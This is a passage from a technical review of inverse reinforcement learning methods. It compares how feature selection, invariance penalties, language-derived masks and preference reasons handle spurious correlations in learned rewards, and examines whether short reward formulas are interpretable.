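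In the feeding task, removing the distractors did not help, because the most misleading input was one that the true reward used. That reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the signed difference in position shrank along with the distance. The network learned to minimise the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A list of polynomial candidates would contain both the signed difference and its square, and a filter could easily pick the wrong one.

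Tien and colleagues also found that too few features can be as harmful as too many. When they hid some relevant information in the feeding task, including what happened to the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99.0% of the time. In the scratching task, more data, larger networks and removing distractors did not produce a policy that could scratch. Adding one feature, recording whether a proper scratch had just happened, greatly improved performance.

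**Noisy preferences.** They simulated people who choose somewhat randomly, give less weight to earlier rewards, skip comparisons between two poor trajectories, or make a mistake 10% of the time. The learned rewards still predicted new comparisons accurately, but the policies trained on them were much worse. The somewhat random person mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons. The reward learned from those labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels on the training trajectories (0.136 against 0.165, where 0 means equivalent), but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited (0.164 against 0.130).

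Noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone. Chance correlations and persistent ones may therefore be hard to separate in practice, although more data should reduce errors that come from chance alone. In one comparison with noisy labels, a larger dataset seemed to make the policy worse.

Larger reward networks did not reliably give better policies. Policies improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. The reward learned by a network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training trajectories (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states reached in policy training (0.707 against 0.598). A simpler reward may therefore generalise better in some cases, but a smaller network can still rely on the wrong input.

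A further experiment, by Tien and colleagues, weakens the case for using the learner's own behaviour. They repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, used the true reward to compare them with one another and with the earlier trajectories, and continued training. The policies were still poor after 50 rounds. The curvature argument guarantees a unique best set of weights for a linear reward with the right features if the learner's distribution is exact, but not for a neural network trained on a few hundred extra trajectories.

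### Comparing groups of demonstrations

Demonstrations in which a persistent correlation varies can also expose it. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) group demonstrations by source and look for one reward that fits every group. The groups can differ in their dynamics, their starting states, or the habits of experts who share a goal.

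Suppose all the experts want to reach the goal, but one group prefers walking on paving and the other prefers grass. Both groups average 0.9 on the goal, but on paving the first averages 0.9 and the second 0.1. Pooling equal numbers of demonstrations from both groups gives an average of 0.5 on paving. A learner can match this average exactly and still be 0.4 too low for the first group and 0.4 too high for the second, because these errors cancel in the pooled data.

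Ovinnikov and colleagues prevent this by squaring the errors within each group. For group e, let μ̂ₑ be the experts' average features and μ_θ the learner's. The method maximises

Σₑ [average log-probability of group e − λ‖μ̂ₑ − μ_θ‖²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (They print the penalty with a plus sign inside the maximisation, which would reward a poor fit, so this is presumably a slip.) A neural network produces the features, and the penalty trains it to avoid features on which the groups disagree. In the example, paving adds 0.16 to the penalty for each group, while the goal need not add anything.

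The first tests used small grids. In one, three groups of experts took different routes from the bottom left corner to the top right, with 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text (a caption gives 400, 25 and 3). Ordinary maximum entropy IRL overfitted to the recorded routes, with or without an L2 penalty. The invariance penalty produced a reward that took account of the different routes. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged this by looking at maps of the learned rewards, so the evidence is mainly qualitative.

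The larger tests used five simulated walking and running robots, with ten expert trajectories each. To make the demonstrations diverse, the researchers added random noise to 30% of the expert's actions. They learned a reward, changed the physics, and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The baselines were the same algorithms without a penalty, and with a penalty that makes the reward change smoothly. These are the true rewards after a change in body mass, using adversarial IRL (AIRL), a method that learns a reward by training a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's:

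| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The invariance penalty had the highest average score in 14 of the 15 combinations of robot and algorithm. But with AIRL, the smoothness penalty did about as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah, so most of the improvement there may come from having any suitable penalty. The invariance penalty's advantage was clearer with a version of maximum entropy IRL adapted to large problems. On Walker2d, for example, that algorithm scored 169 without a penalty, 917 with the smoothness penalty and 2,520 with the invariance penalty.

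Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each robot and reported the best settings. They call this tuning the main limitation, because the right value depends strongly on the data and the environment. Someone with only demonstrations could not use the true reward to find that value. They also say that their penalty relies on a linear formulation and that invariant features can be too conservative, so the method may discard something useful.

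The robot experiments show better transfer, but they don't include a known misleading feature like paving, so they don't show that removing a persistent correlation caused the improvement. The penalty also can't help if paving and the goal coincide in every group. If the groups really want different things, the penalty may remove a feature that matters to some of them.

### Asking what matters

A person can often say in a few words which features matter. "Go to the goal" makes it fairly clear that paving doesn't matter, even if every demonstration is consistent with a preference for paving. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses instructions like this to tell a robot which parts of its state to ignore.

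In one experiment, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state contains 19 numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the other objects. For each demonstration, the language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct answer keeps only the six numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

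Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises any change in the reward:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × Σ |reward after changing an irrelevant number − original reward|

The reward network still receives all 19 numbers, but the penalty trains it not to use some of them. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero is simpler and resembles ordinary feature selection.

In simulation, Minyoung Hwang and colleagues defined 242 preferences by making each of five features desirable, undesirable or irrelevant. They trained on 40 preferences and fine-tuned on 30 others, then checked how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. A baseline that received the instruction without relevance marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero required up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL.

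The difference between applying the penalty and setting numbers to zero grew when the language model made mistakes. With perfect marks, both methods beat the baseline. With marks from GPT-4o, the penalty remained effective, but setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially as demonstrations increased. Setting a wrongly marked number to zero removes its information permanently, whereas under a penalty the demonstrations can still outweigh the error. This favours a gentle penalty over a strict filter whenever the source of the selection is unreliable.

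GPT-4o marked relevant numbers more accurately when the instructions were clear. It then kept every relevant number, though about 21% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and about 47% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare each demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the instruction. This reduced the irrelevant share of the kept numbers to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose to 12%.

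The researchers also tested Masked IRL on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts covering 50 preferences. They used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of test trajectories, and measured regret as the difference in true reward between that pick and the actual best trajectory in the set. Masked IRL had 59.4% less regret than the baseline with perfect marks and 44.8% less with marks from GPT-4o. The researchers caution that the tasks were relatively constrained and that errors in the marks could make the reward less reliable.

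### Asking for reasons

The newer ReCouPLe method uses explanations of preferences instead of instructions. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested it on almost the same problem as the goal-and-paving one. A robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube is always the same colour, and the test swaps the colours.

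In ReCouPLe, each comparison of two trajectories comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of trajectory features. ReCouPLe then splits each trajectory's features into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. Training requires the part along the direction to explain the preference, and the stricter version also pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both trajectories.

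The tasks differ in which colour goes with the larger cube. It is red when the robot picks up or pulls a cube, and blue when it places or pushes one. Training on several tasks at once therefore provides some of the variation that an invariance penalty would use, even without reasons. The results for picking up a cube, with camera images as input, help to separate the two effects. The table gives the accuracy on comparisons with swapped colours:

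| Training | Without reasons | With reasons (stricter version) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking only | 16.7% | Not reported |
| Picking and pushing | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| All four tasks | 53.3% | 96.0% |

A score of 16.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the reward relied on colour and so usually scored the wrong cube higher. Without reasons, adding one task with the opposite colours did not help, but adding three tasks did. Reasons greatly improved accuracy in both cases.

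The gains were smaller when the robot received numerical states instead of images. Adding reasons to the comparisons raised accuracy on picking from 60.0% to 82.0% with two tasks, but lowered accuracy on pulling from 90.7% to 86.0% with four. Removing the part of the method that stops other features from explaining the preference lowered average accuracy over two tasks from 87.2% to 72.6%. Accuracy on picking was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

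A program generated all of these preferences and reasons, and the tests took place in simulation. Minjune Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be unreliable or expensive to collect. People may also give a reason that is true but incomplete. For example, they may mention the goal but forget to say that they would rather not walk through a flower bed. The strict version would then discourage a reward function that uses the flower bed to explain that choice.

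### What each approach adds

Choosing fewer features doesn't by itself add any information about which of two coinciding features the expert wants. The approaches that can separate them all draw on something else:

| Approach | Information it adds | When it can separate the goal from paving |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on expert trajectories | None | Never, if they coincide in every demonstration |
| L1 penalty within IRL | What the expert could have done instead | When the simulator allows one without the other |
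| Active choice of environment | Demonstrations under other dynamics | When an available environment separates them |
| Invariance penalty | Which source each demonstration came from | When the groups share the goal but differ on paving |
| Masks from instructions | A person's words and a language model's interpretation | When the instruction makes clear that paving is irrelevant |
| Reasons for preferences | A person's explanation of a choice | When the reason mentions the goal and leaves out nothing important |

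## Do small feature sets do better in experiments?

In their first paper, Baimukashev and colleagues tested their claim directly by running maximum entropy IRL on the same demonstrations with five different feature sets and comparing the resulting policies.

The three tasks come from Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated environments. In Pendulum, the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there. In CartPole, it moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link arm until the tip reaches a certain height.

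For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward until it reached published benchmark scores. They recorded 200 trajectories each for Pendulum and CartPole and 100 for Acrobot, then treated the reward as unknown. After 100 rounds of fitting, they ran each learned policy from 10 starting conditions and scored it with the true reward:

| Features in the learned reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
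|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the filter | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random choice | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Benchmark policy trained on the true reward | −156.99 ± 88.7 | 500 ± 0 | −73.5 ± 18.2 |

The CartPole score is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The Acrobot score is minus the number of steps the arm needs to reach the target, so −500 means the arm never reached it.

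Feature selection clearly beats the full feature list on only one of the three tasks, CartPole. It scores 4 points higher on Pendulum and 2 points lower on Acrobot. Baimukashev and colleagues don't report the spread of their own scores, but the benchmark policy's score on Pendulum varies by 88.7 between runs, so a ten-run average would typically be off by about 28. The same calculation gives about 6 for Acrobot. Both differences are well within these margins, as is the hand-picked features' small lead on Pendulum.

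A short feature list is not enough by itself. The "state variables only" lists, which have 3, 4 and 6 features with Gymnasium's standard state variables, failed on all three tasks. In CartPole, the pole fell after about 8 steps, roughly as fast as if the cart had been pushed in one direction the whole time. A reward linear in the pole's angle could cause this, because it is highest at one extreme of the angle rather than when the pole is upright.

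Baimukashev and colleagues describe their selected feature lists as significantly shorter than the full ones, but their text gives no counts, so the results don't show how performance changes with the number of features. They also say the method reaches benchmark results on every task, but on Acrobot the learned policy takes 135 steps, compared with 74 for the benchmark policy.

### Why did the full list fail on CartPole?

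Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations may be responsible, but they did not test this. The estimate from section 3 makes chance correlations an unlikely cause. With 14 candidates and 200 demonstrations, fitting the full list should lower the log-probability of a new demonstration by about 14/400, or 0.035. Acrobot has 27 candidates and only 100 demonstrations, which gives 0.135, yet the full list worked well there. (The estimate assumes that some weighted sum of the candidates is the correct reward, so it is only a rough guide.)

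An alternative explanation is that the fitting had not finished. The paper lists one learning rate for each task, and a rate that works for a short list of features may work poorly for a longer one, especially if the features have very different scales. The rescaling step in section 2 is part of the follow-up method.

Another possible explanation is that no selection from the candidate list can express CartPole's true reward. That reward is +1 for every step with the pole upright, and the list has no constant. If the learned reward is minus the squared angle of the pole, for example, every step carries a small penalty. Because the episode ends when the pole falls, the agent may get the highest total reward by dropping it immediately. Whether a learned reward has this flaw depends on the signs of its weights, and the flaw can occur without noise.

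The researchers also used the Wasserstein distance to compare the states that the learner and the expert visited. It measures the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to turn it into the other. On Pendulum and Acrobot, this distance was considerably lower with selected features than with all features, although the returns were almost the same. The researchers plotted no distances for CartPole.

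They present this as a benefit of using fewer features, and again suggest spurious correlations as the reason. But they also prove that a learner that matches the expert on every candidate feature has the same mean and covariance as the expert, so the full list should do at least as well on those two measures. It could still do worse on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the whole distribution, but a simpler explanation is that the learner never achieved the match. In that case, a short list does better because it is easier to fit in 100 rounds.

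Since only the starting conditions varied between test runs, these experiments provide no evidence about changed environments.

### Walking and running robots

The follow-up method had a harder test, on four simulated robots that have to move forward without using too much torque. Baimukashev and colleagues averaged the returns over 10 runs with each of three random seeds. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of features:

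| Robot | Selected | State variables only | Hand-made | Random choice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,110 ± 198 (10) | 1,222 ± 606 (11) | 975 ± 382 | 471 ± 816 | 2,901 ± 16 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 ± 296 (16) | 1,157 ± 383 (17) | 1,233 ± 209 | 46 ± 151 | 4,242 ± 31 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 ± 204 (12) | 4,923 ± 904 (17) | 4,991 ± 149 | −213 ± 598 | 6,806 ± 113 |
| Ant | 2,236 ± 987 (20) | 1,681 ± 1,000 (27) | 1,095 ± 552 | −777 ± 372 | 1,970 ± 938 |

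Among the learned rewards, the one using the selected features gave the highest average return on every robot. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the policy trained on it achieved between 73% and 81% of the expert's return. On Ant, its average return was higher than the expert's, but the spreads are so wide that this is weak evidence that it performed better.

However, the table doesn't include results for the full set of candidate features, which Baimukashev and colleagues call impractical for robots with so many state variables. The main comparison is therefore between the selected features and the raw state variables, both of which are small sets. On Walker2d, for example, 16 selected features did far better than 17 state variables. This is good evidence that the filter finds more useful features than the raw state provides, but it doesn't show that 16 features are better than all 1,139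 candidates.

They also compared their method with AIRL and with a related method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL):

| Robot | Selected features | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,110 ± 198 | 1,289 ± 165 | 628 ± 59 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 ± 296 | 1,856 ± 89 | 872 ± 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 ± 204 | 5,264 ± 88 | 2,186 ± 287 |
| Ant | 2,236 ± 987 | −1,189 ± 570 | −389 ± 229 |

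Rewards built from selected features beat AIRL by a wide margin on three robots. On HalfCheetah, the margin is only about 5%, which is slightly more than the spread of the selected-feature scores.

Baimukashev and colleagues report that the adversarial reward networks have 609 parameters for all four robots, compared with 10 to 20 weights for the selected features. They attribute their better results to this difference, since a smaller reward model needs less data. The figure of 609 probably applies only to Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which have 17 inputs. With 32 hidden units, a network has 609 parameters for 17 inputs, but it would have 417 for Hopper's 11 inputs and 929 for Ant's 27.

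That may be true, but the methods differ in much more than the number of features. One fits a linear reward by matching averages, while the others train a neural network against the learner, which can be unstable. The filter also learned from a half-trained agent's trajectories. AIRL's results depend heavily on how researchers set it up. In experiments by Ovinnikov and colleagues, a smoothness penalty greatly raised its score on Walker2d without removing any features.

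For HalfCheetah, Baimukashev and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true one on 150 expert trajectories. The total rewards per trajectory had a correlation of 0.78, so the learned reward explains about 61% of the variation in the true reward. This is impressive for a method that was not given the true reward. But the comparison covers only good behaviour, and a reward must also score bad behaviour low. The return of 5,514 is better evidence on this point, because a policy in training passes through many bad states before it learns to run.

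The paper also says the learned rewards are robust to changes in the dynamics because they use only state features, citing earlier work on AIRL. Its experiments do not change the dynamics, and the same reasoning would apply to a reward with a thousand state features.

### New roads and new layouts

Some of the older methods from section 2 faced new environments. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) claim that the features their regression trees construct can carry a reward into any environment where the basic conditions still make sense. On their project page, Levine and colleagues show videos of learned driving policies on a stretch of simulated highway that was not part of the training. The page also has scores for several methods, although it is unclear whether these come from the new stretch too. These are the scores for imitating a "lawful" driver, whose average speed was 2.410:

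| Method | Mispredictions | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

The tree method, which selects features, did best in the highway experiment, where many features were irrelevant. But it also builds conjunctions of features, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm cannot do, so the difference in their performance has at least two possible causes.

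The two MMPBoost rows make a cleaner comparison because only the starting list differs. Starting from one feature helped on all three measures. Levine and colleagues chose that feature because they knew that it was relevant and that the other algorithms often got it wrong. When they started from a lane feature instead, the average speed was only 1.503, though the other two scores were similar.

The version that started from the speed feature matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly, but in the videos it sometimes sped in the right lane, something the lawful driver avoids. When it imitated an "outlaw" driver, who slows down only near the police, it often sped past police cars. A reward can therefore do well on average measures and still miss the rule that defines the expert's behaviour.

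Levine and colleagues (2011) came closer to isolating the effect of sparsity by running maximum entropy IRL with and without a Laplace prior, which acts as an L1 penalty. They used 32 × 32 grids with randomly placed coloured objects, where the true reward depended on the distances to two colours. They then added irrelevant colours, which increased the number of binary features from 128 to 768, while the learner still had only 32 demonstrations of eight steps each.

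They tested each learned reward on the original grid and on four new ones with the objects moved. This is a useful test of persistent correlations, because an irrelevant object that happens to be next to a relevant one will probably be somewhere else in a new layout.

Levine and colleagues report that the Laplace prior improved the results, which they show as curves. But the linear reward was inaccurate with or without the prior, because the true reward depended on a combination of two conditions. Their own Gaussian process method can represent such combinations. With 16 or more demonstrations, it did as well as the true reward, and with 32 it still did as they added colours. The method also penalises the number of relevant inputs, so it is sparse in one sense. On this task, being able to represent the reward seems to have mattered more than the penalty.

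Choi and Kim used similar grids, with ten new layouts for each training layout. Their reward lost less return than the tree method's, which had about five times as many features. But the Gaussian process method did about as well as theirs when the expert was optimal, and slightly better on a simulated highway. When the expert acted at random 20% of the time, Choi and Kim's method did best, which they suspect was because their model of the expert allows for mistakes. The number of features doesn't explain these results.

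They also used human data from 500 trips by 10 taxi drivers in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments. They report that their method predicted the drivers' behaviour with high accuracy. Because nobody knows a taxi driver's true reward, an experiment like this can only measure how accurate the predictions are, not how much return a learned reward would lose in a different city. Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method on human demonstrations or real robots.

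More recent work on transfer often uses methods other than feature selection. Gui (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, describes a method that learns one abstract reward from demonstrations in at least two versions of a task, then uses it to train an agent in another version. The method succeeded on unseen versions of several simulated tasks. But the demonstrations come from different versions, so they already contain some of the variation that can expose a persistent correlation.

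### Changed dynamics

Shehab and colleagues tested whether rewards transfer when the dynamics change. They learned rewards on the open grid from section 2, where the expert's desire for home and water varied over time. They then planned with each reward on two other grids, one with walls and one with sticky cells, where every action left the agent in place with probability 0.8.

The score is the log-probability that each policy assigns to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better. The text calls it a negative log-likelihood, but the values have the opposite sign. If these are averages per action, choosing among the five actions at random would score −1.61.

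| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Planned with the rank method's reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Original policy, reused without planning | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Planned with dynamic IRL's reward | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Planned with maximum entropy IRL's reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

On the grid with walls, planning with the rank method's reward closed 94% of the gap between reusing the original policy and planning with the true reward. On the sticky grid, it closed 73%. In three of the four other cases, planning with a learned reward did worse than reusing the original policy, so inferring a reward does not always transfer better than copying behaviour.

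The result fits the claim that a reward with few features transfers well, but other differences between the methods could also explain it. The maximum entropy baseline received only the two true features and still did worst on the sticky grid, because its weights could not change over time. Dynamic IRL, an earlier method for rewards that change over time, received far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many.

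A useful control would be another reward from the same set, chosen without minimising the rank. The simplest choice is the logarithm of the expert's policy, which also reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly on the original grid. If that reward transferred just as well, the small number of features would not explain the success.

Shehab and colleagues searched for the moments when a reward changed using a different form of sparsity, a preference for rewards that change rarely. The true reward changed five times. The method found 1.1 changes on average with 200,000 trajectories and 3.5 with a million. They point out that the method explains the data with a simpler reward under uncertainty. But the simpler answers were wrong, scoring 0.39 with 200,000 trajectories and 0.73 with a million, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true timing and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

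### An experiment that would isolate sparsity

None of these experiments varies only the number of features kept and then tests the rewards in environments where the correlations have changed. Tien and colleagues removed known distractors from a robot's reward, but they learned the reward from preferences with a neural network and tested it in the original environment.

A grid world would be a good place to start because a computer can find its optimal policies exactly, so training failures would not confuse the results. Suppose the true reward has five features, and the candidate list contains these five and 95 distractors. Ninety distractors are unrelated to the reward. The other five are linked distractors, each of which has a 0.8 correlation with one of the real features in the training environment, much like paving and the goal.

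The experimenters would keep 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 candidate features, using the same demonstrations and fitting procedure each time. They would do this once with the filter and once with an L1 penalty, and would also fit a reward to the five real features for comparison. If a short list helps by avoiding chance correlations, its advantage should shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. Repeating the experiment with 20, 150 and 1,000 demonstrations would test this.

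They would then plan with each reward in the original environment, in one where the linked distractors are independent of the real features, and in one where the correlation between them is −0.8. They could score the resulting policies on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy under the true reward gets 100. A list that contains a linked distractor instead of the real feature should do well in the original environment and badly when the correlation reverses. The full list might do better in the reversed case, because IRL may still separate the two features.

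If the full list fails, changing one thing at a time would help to find the cause:

| Possible cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Chance correlations | Replace the measured feature averages with averages over 100,000 expert trajectories |
| Persistent correlations | Add demonstrations from an environment where the linked features vary independently |
| Unfinished fitting | Rescale the features and run more rounds |
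| A reward that favours ending early | Give every episode the same length |

The experiment would also need repeated runs. If scores vary by 20 points between runs, it would need about 16 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, and about 63 for a difference of 10 points.

A smaller version could use CartPole, where the original gap was largest. Testing every number of features from 1 to 14, with 200 or 20,000 demonstrations and 16 runs of each combination, requires 448 fits. If each fit trains 100 policies for 100,000 steps, the experiment needs about 4.5 billion simulation steps, which would take one processor about ten days at 5,000 steps per second. Testing the learned rewards with a longer pole or a heavier cart would add time, but each test trains only one new policy per reward instead of 100.

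## Can a short reward formula show what a policy is trying to achieve?

Baimukashev and colleagues describe their learned rewards as transparent, meaning that a person can see which features count and edit them. Their example is the reward for HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged running robot:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

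Each s is one of the robot's 17 state variables, rescaled so that 0 is the variable's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The formula uses 11 of these variables and has 12 terms once the brackets are multiplied out.

### What the variables measure

The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a page of the Gymnasium documentation, lists what each variable measures. It disagrees with two of the four descriptions that Baimukashev and colleagues give when they explain the formula:

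| Variable | Gymnasium documentation | Baimukashev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| s₂ | Angle of the back thigh | Angular velocity of a rotor |
| s₈ | Forward velocity | Forward velocity |
| s₉ | Vertical velocity | Angular velocity along the y-axis |
| s₁₆ | Angular velocity of the front foot | Angular velocity of a rotor |

The mix-up may have started in the documentation. The Farama Foundation's older page, which covers the version of the robot the researchers used, describes s₉ as a coordinate but gives its unit as metres per second. It also describes both s₂ and s₁₁ as the "angle of the second rotor", although s₁₁ is an angular velocity.

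Of the other variables, s₀ is the height of the front of the body, s₁ is the body's tilt, and s₁₀ is how fast the tilt changes. The variables s₃, s₅ and s₆ are the angles of the back shin, front thigh and front shin, and s₁₁ is the angular velocity of the back thigh.

### Reading the terms

The easiest term to interpret is 1.59s₈, which rewards running forward. Five other terms contain s₈, so the full weight on forward velocity depends on the robot's posture. That weight is 1.59 when everything else is average, drops to 0.45 when the back thigh's angular velocity is two standard deviations below average, and reaches zero at about 2.8 standard deviations below. So in most postures, running faster increases the learned reward, as it does the true reward, which is forward velocity minus a small penalty for torque.

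The term −1.24s₉² penalises vertical movement, up or down. Baimukashev and colleagues read it as a penalty on rotation and found it sensible because the robot should mainly move along the x-axis. That reason fits a penalty on vertical velocity even better. Since the term seemed reasonable under the wrong label, sounding reasonable is only weak evidence that a reading is correct.

The formula includes the body's rotation in the term 1.03s₁₀²s₅, which rewards rotation in either direction when the front thigh's angle is above average and penalises it when the angle is below average.

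Products like this are hard to read because the sign of one variable's effect depends on the others. Baimukashev and colleagues say that s₂ and s₁₆ have negative weights, matching the torque penalty in the true reward. But both variables appear only in products. Collecting the terms that contain s₂ gives −(0.38 + 0.83s₀)s₂s₆, so the effect of increasing s₂ by one standard deviation varies as follows:

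| Height (s₀) | Front shin angle (s₆) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above average | 1 above average | −1.21 |
| 1 above average | 1 below average | +1.21 |
| 1 below average | 1 above average | +0.45 |
| 1 below average | 1 below average | −0.45 |

The term −0.06s₈s₁₆ has the same problem. When the robot runs faster than average, the term penalises rotating the front foot in one direction and rewards rotating it in the other. These swap when the robot runs slower than average. A torque penalty would instead discourage effort in both directions at every speed.

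The missing torque penalty does little harm on this robot. With six torques between −1 and 1, the true penalty is at most 0.6 per step, while the expert earned about 6.8 per step.

The rescaling also makes the weights hard to compare. The weight of 1.59 is the reward for each standard deviation of forward velocity. If the expert's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the reward is 3.18 per m/s, and if the standard deviation is 2 m/s, it is 0.80 per m/s. The weights of 1.59 and −1.24 therefore don't show how much bouncing the robot should accept for an extra 1 m/s.

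### Two checks

Baimukashev and colleagues made two checks that bear on their interpretation. The first is the correlation of 0.78 between learned and true returns from section 6. It appears to have been computed on the same expert demonstrations that the method learned from, so it doesn't show how well the formula scores new runs. It is also weak evidence about individual terms, because the true return is mostly the distance covered, and the velocity term alone might produce a similar correlation. Computing the correlation for the velocity term alone would show whether the other 11 terms contribute anything to the match.

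In the second check, they multiplied the coefficient of s₈ by 2 and by 0.5 and trained a new policy each time. The expert's mean velocity was 0.12 ± 0.10, compared with 0.17 ± 0.18 for the policy with the doubled coefficient and 0.09 ± 0.08 for the one with the halved coefficient.

The changes are in the expected direction, but the spreads overlap heavily. If the spreads describe variation between ten runs, the difference of 0.08 between the fast and slow policies has a standard error of about 0.06. The means could be much more precise if the spreads instead describe variation between moments within long runs.

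A comparison with the unedited learned reward would also help. The policy trained on that reward earned 81% of the expert's return, so its velocity on this scale might be about 0.10, only slightly above the slow policy's 0.09. The unit of velocity is unclear. An expert that earns 6.8 per step must run at about 7 m/s, so 0.12 is probably not in metres per second.

The direction of the change is weak evidence in any case, because the mathematics of optimal policies guarantees it. Suppose policy 1 is best under the weights θ, and policy 2 is best after someone adds δ to the weight of one feature. Write m₁ and m₂ for the two policies' expectations of that feature. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own reward:

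θ·μ₁ ≥ θ·μ₂

θ·μ₂ + δm₂ ≥ θ·μ₁ + δm₁

Adding the two lines gives δm₂ ≥ δm₁, so raising a feature's weight never lowers its expectation if training finds the best policy. An entropy bonus also cancels out. Doubling the weight on s₈ would therefore have made the robot run at least as fast as before, even if the expert had cared about something else.

### Edits that could prove a reading wrong

An edit is still a better test than inspection, because it turns an interpretation into a prediction about behaviour. Several edits to the HalfCheetah formula would be more informative than changing the velocity weight:

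- **Increase the penalty on s₉².** If s₉ is vertical velocity, the robot should bounce less. If it is rotation, the body should rotate less. Measuring both would probably show which label is right.
- **Make the weight on s₈s₁₆ ten times larger.** If this term acts as a torque penalty, the robot should use less torque.
- **Delete every term except 1.59s₈.** If the new policy runs in the same way as the old one, the other terms are not needed to explain how it runs.

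Reading a reward formula is not enough to tell what a policy is trying to achieve, because the effect of a term depends on the physics as well as its weight. For example, a penalty on bouncing might also make a robot slower if it can't run fast without leaving the ground.

### Reading a neural reward

Researchers who use neural networks as rewards have no formula to read. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) adapted tools for interpreting other kinds of networks to reward functions, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

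Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. They then computed a saliency map, which shows how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. Computing the true reward requires locating the goal in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covers it afterwards. But the saliency map showed that the network relied mainly on the image after the move. They guessed that the network returned 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was, because the agent hides the block when it reaches it.

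They tested the guess with images made by hand. The network gave a reward close to 1 when there was no goal block, close to 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent was on one of them, and below 0 when there were many blocks.

This network looks unsafe, yet training on it produced good policies even in a new grid with two goals. There it gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the network would fail badly in a grid with an object that removes all the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

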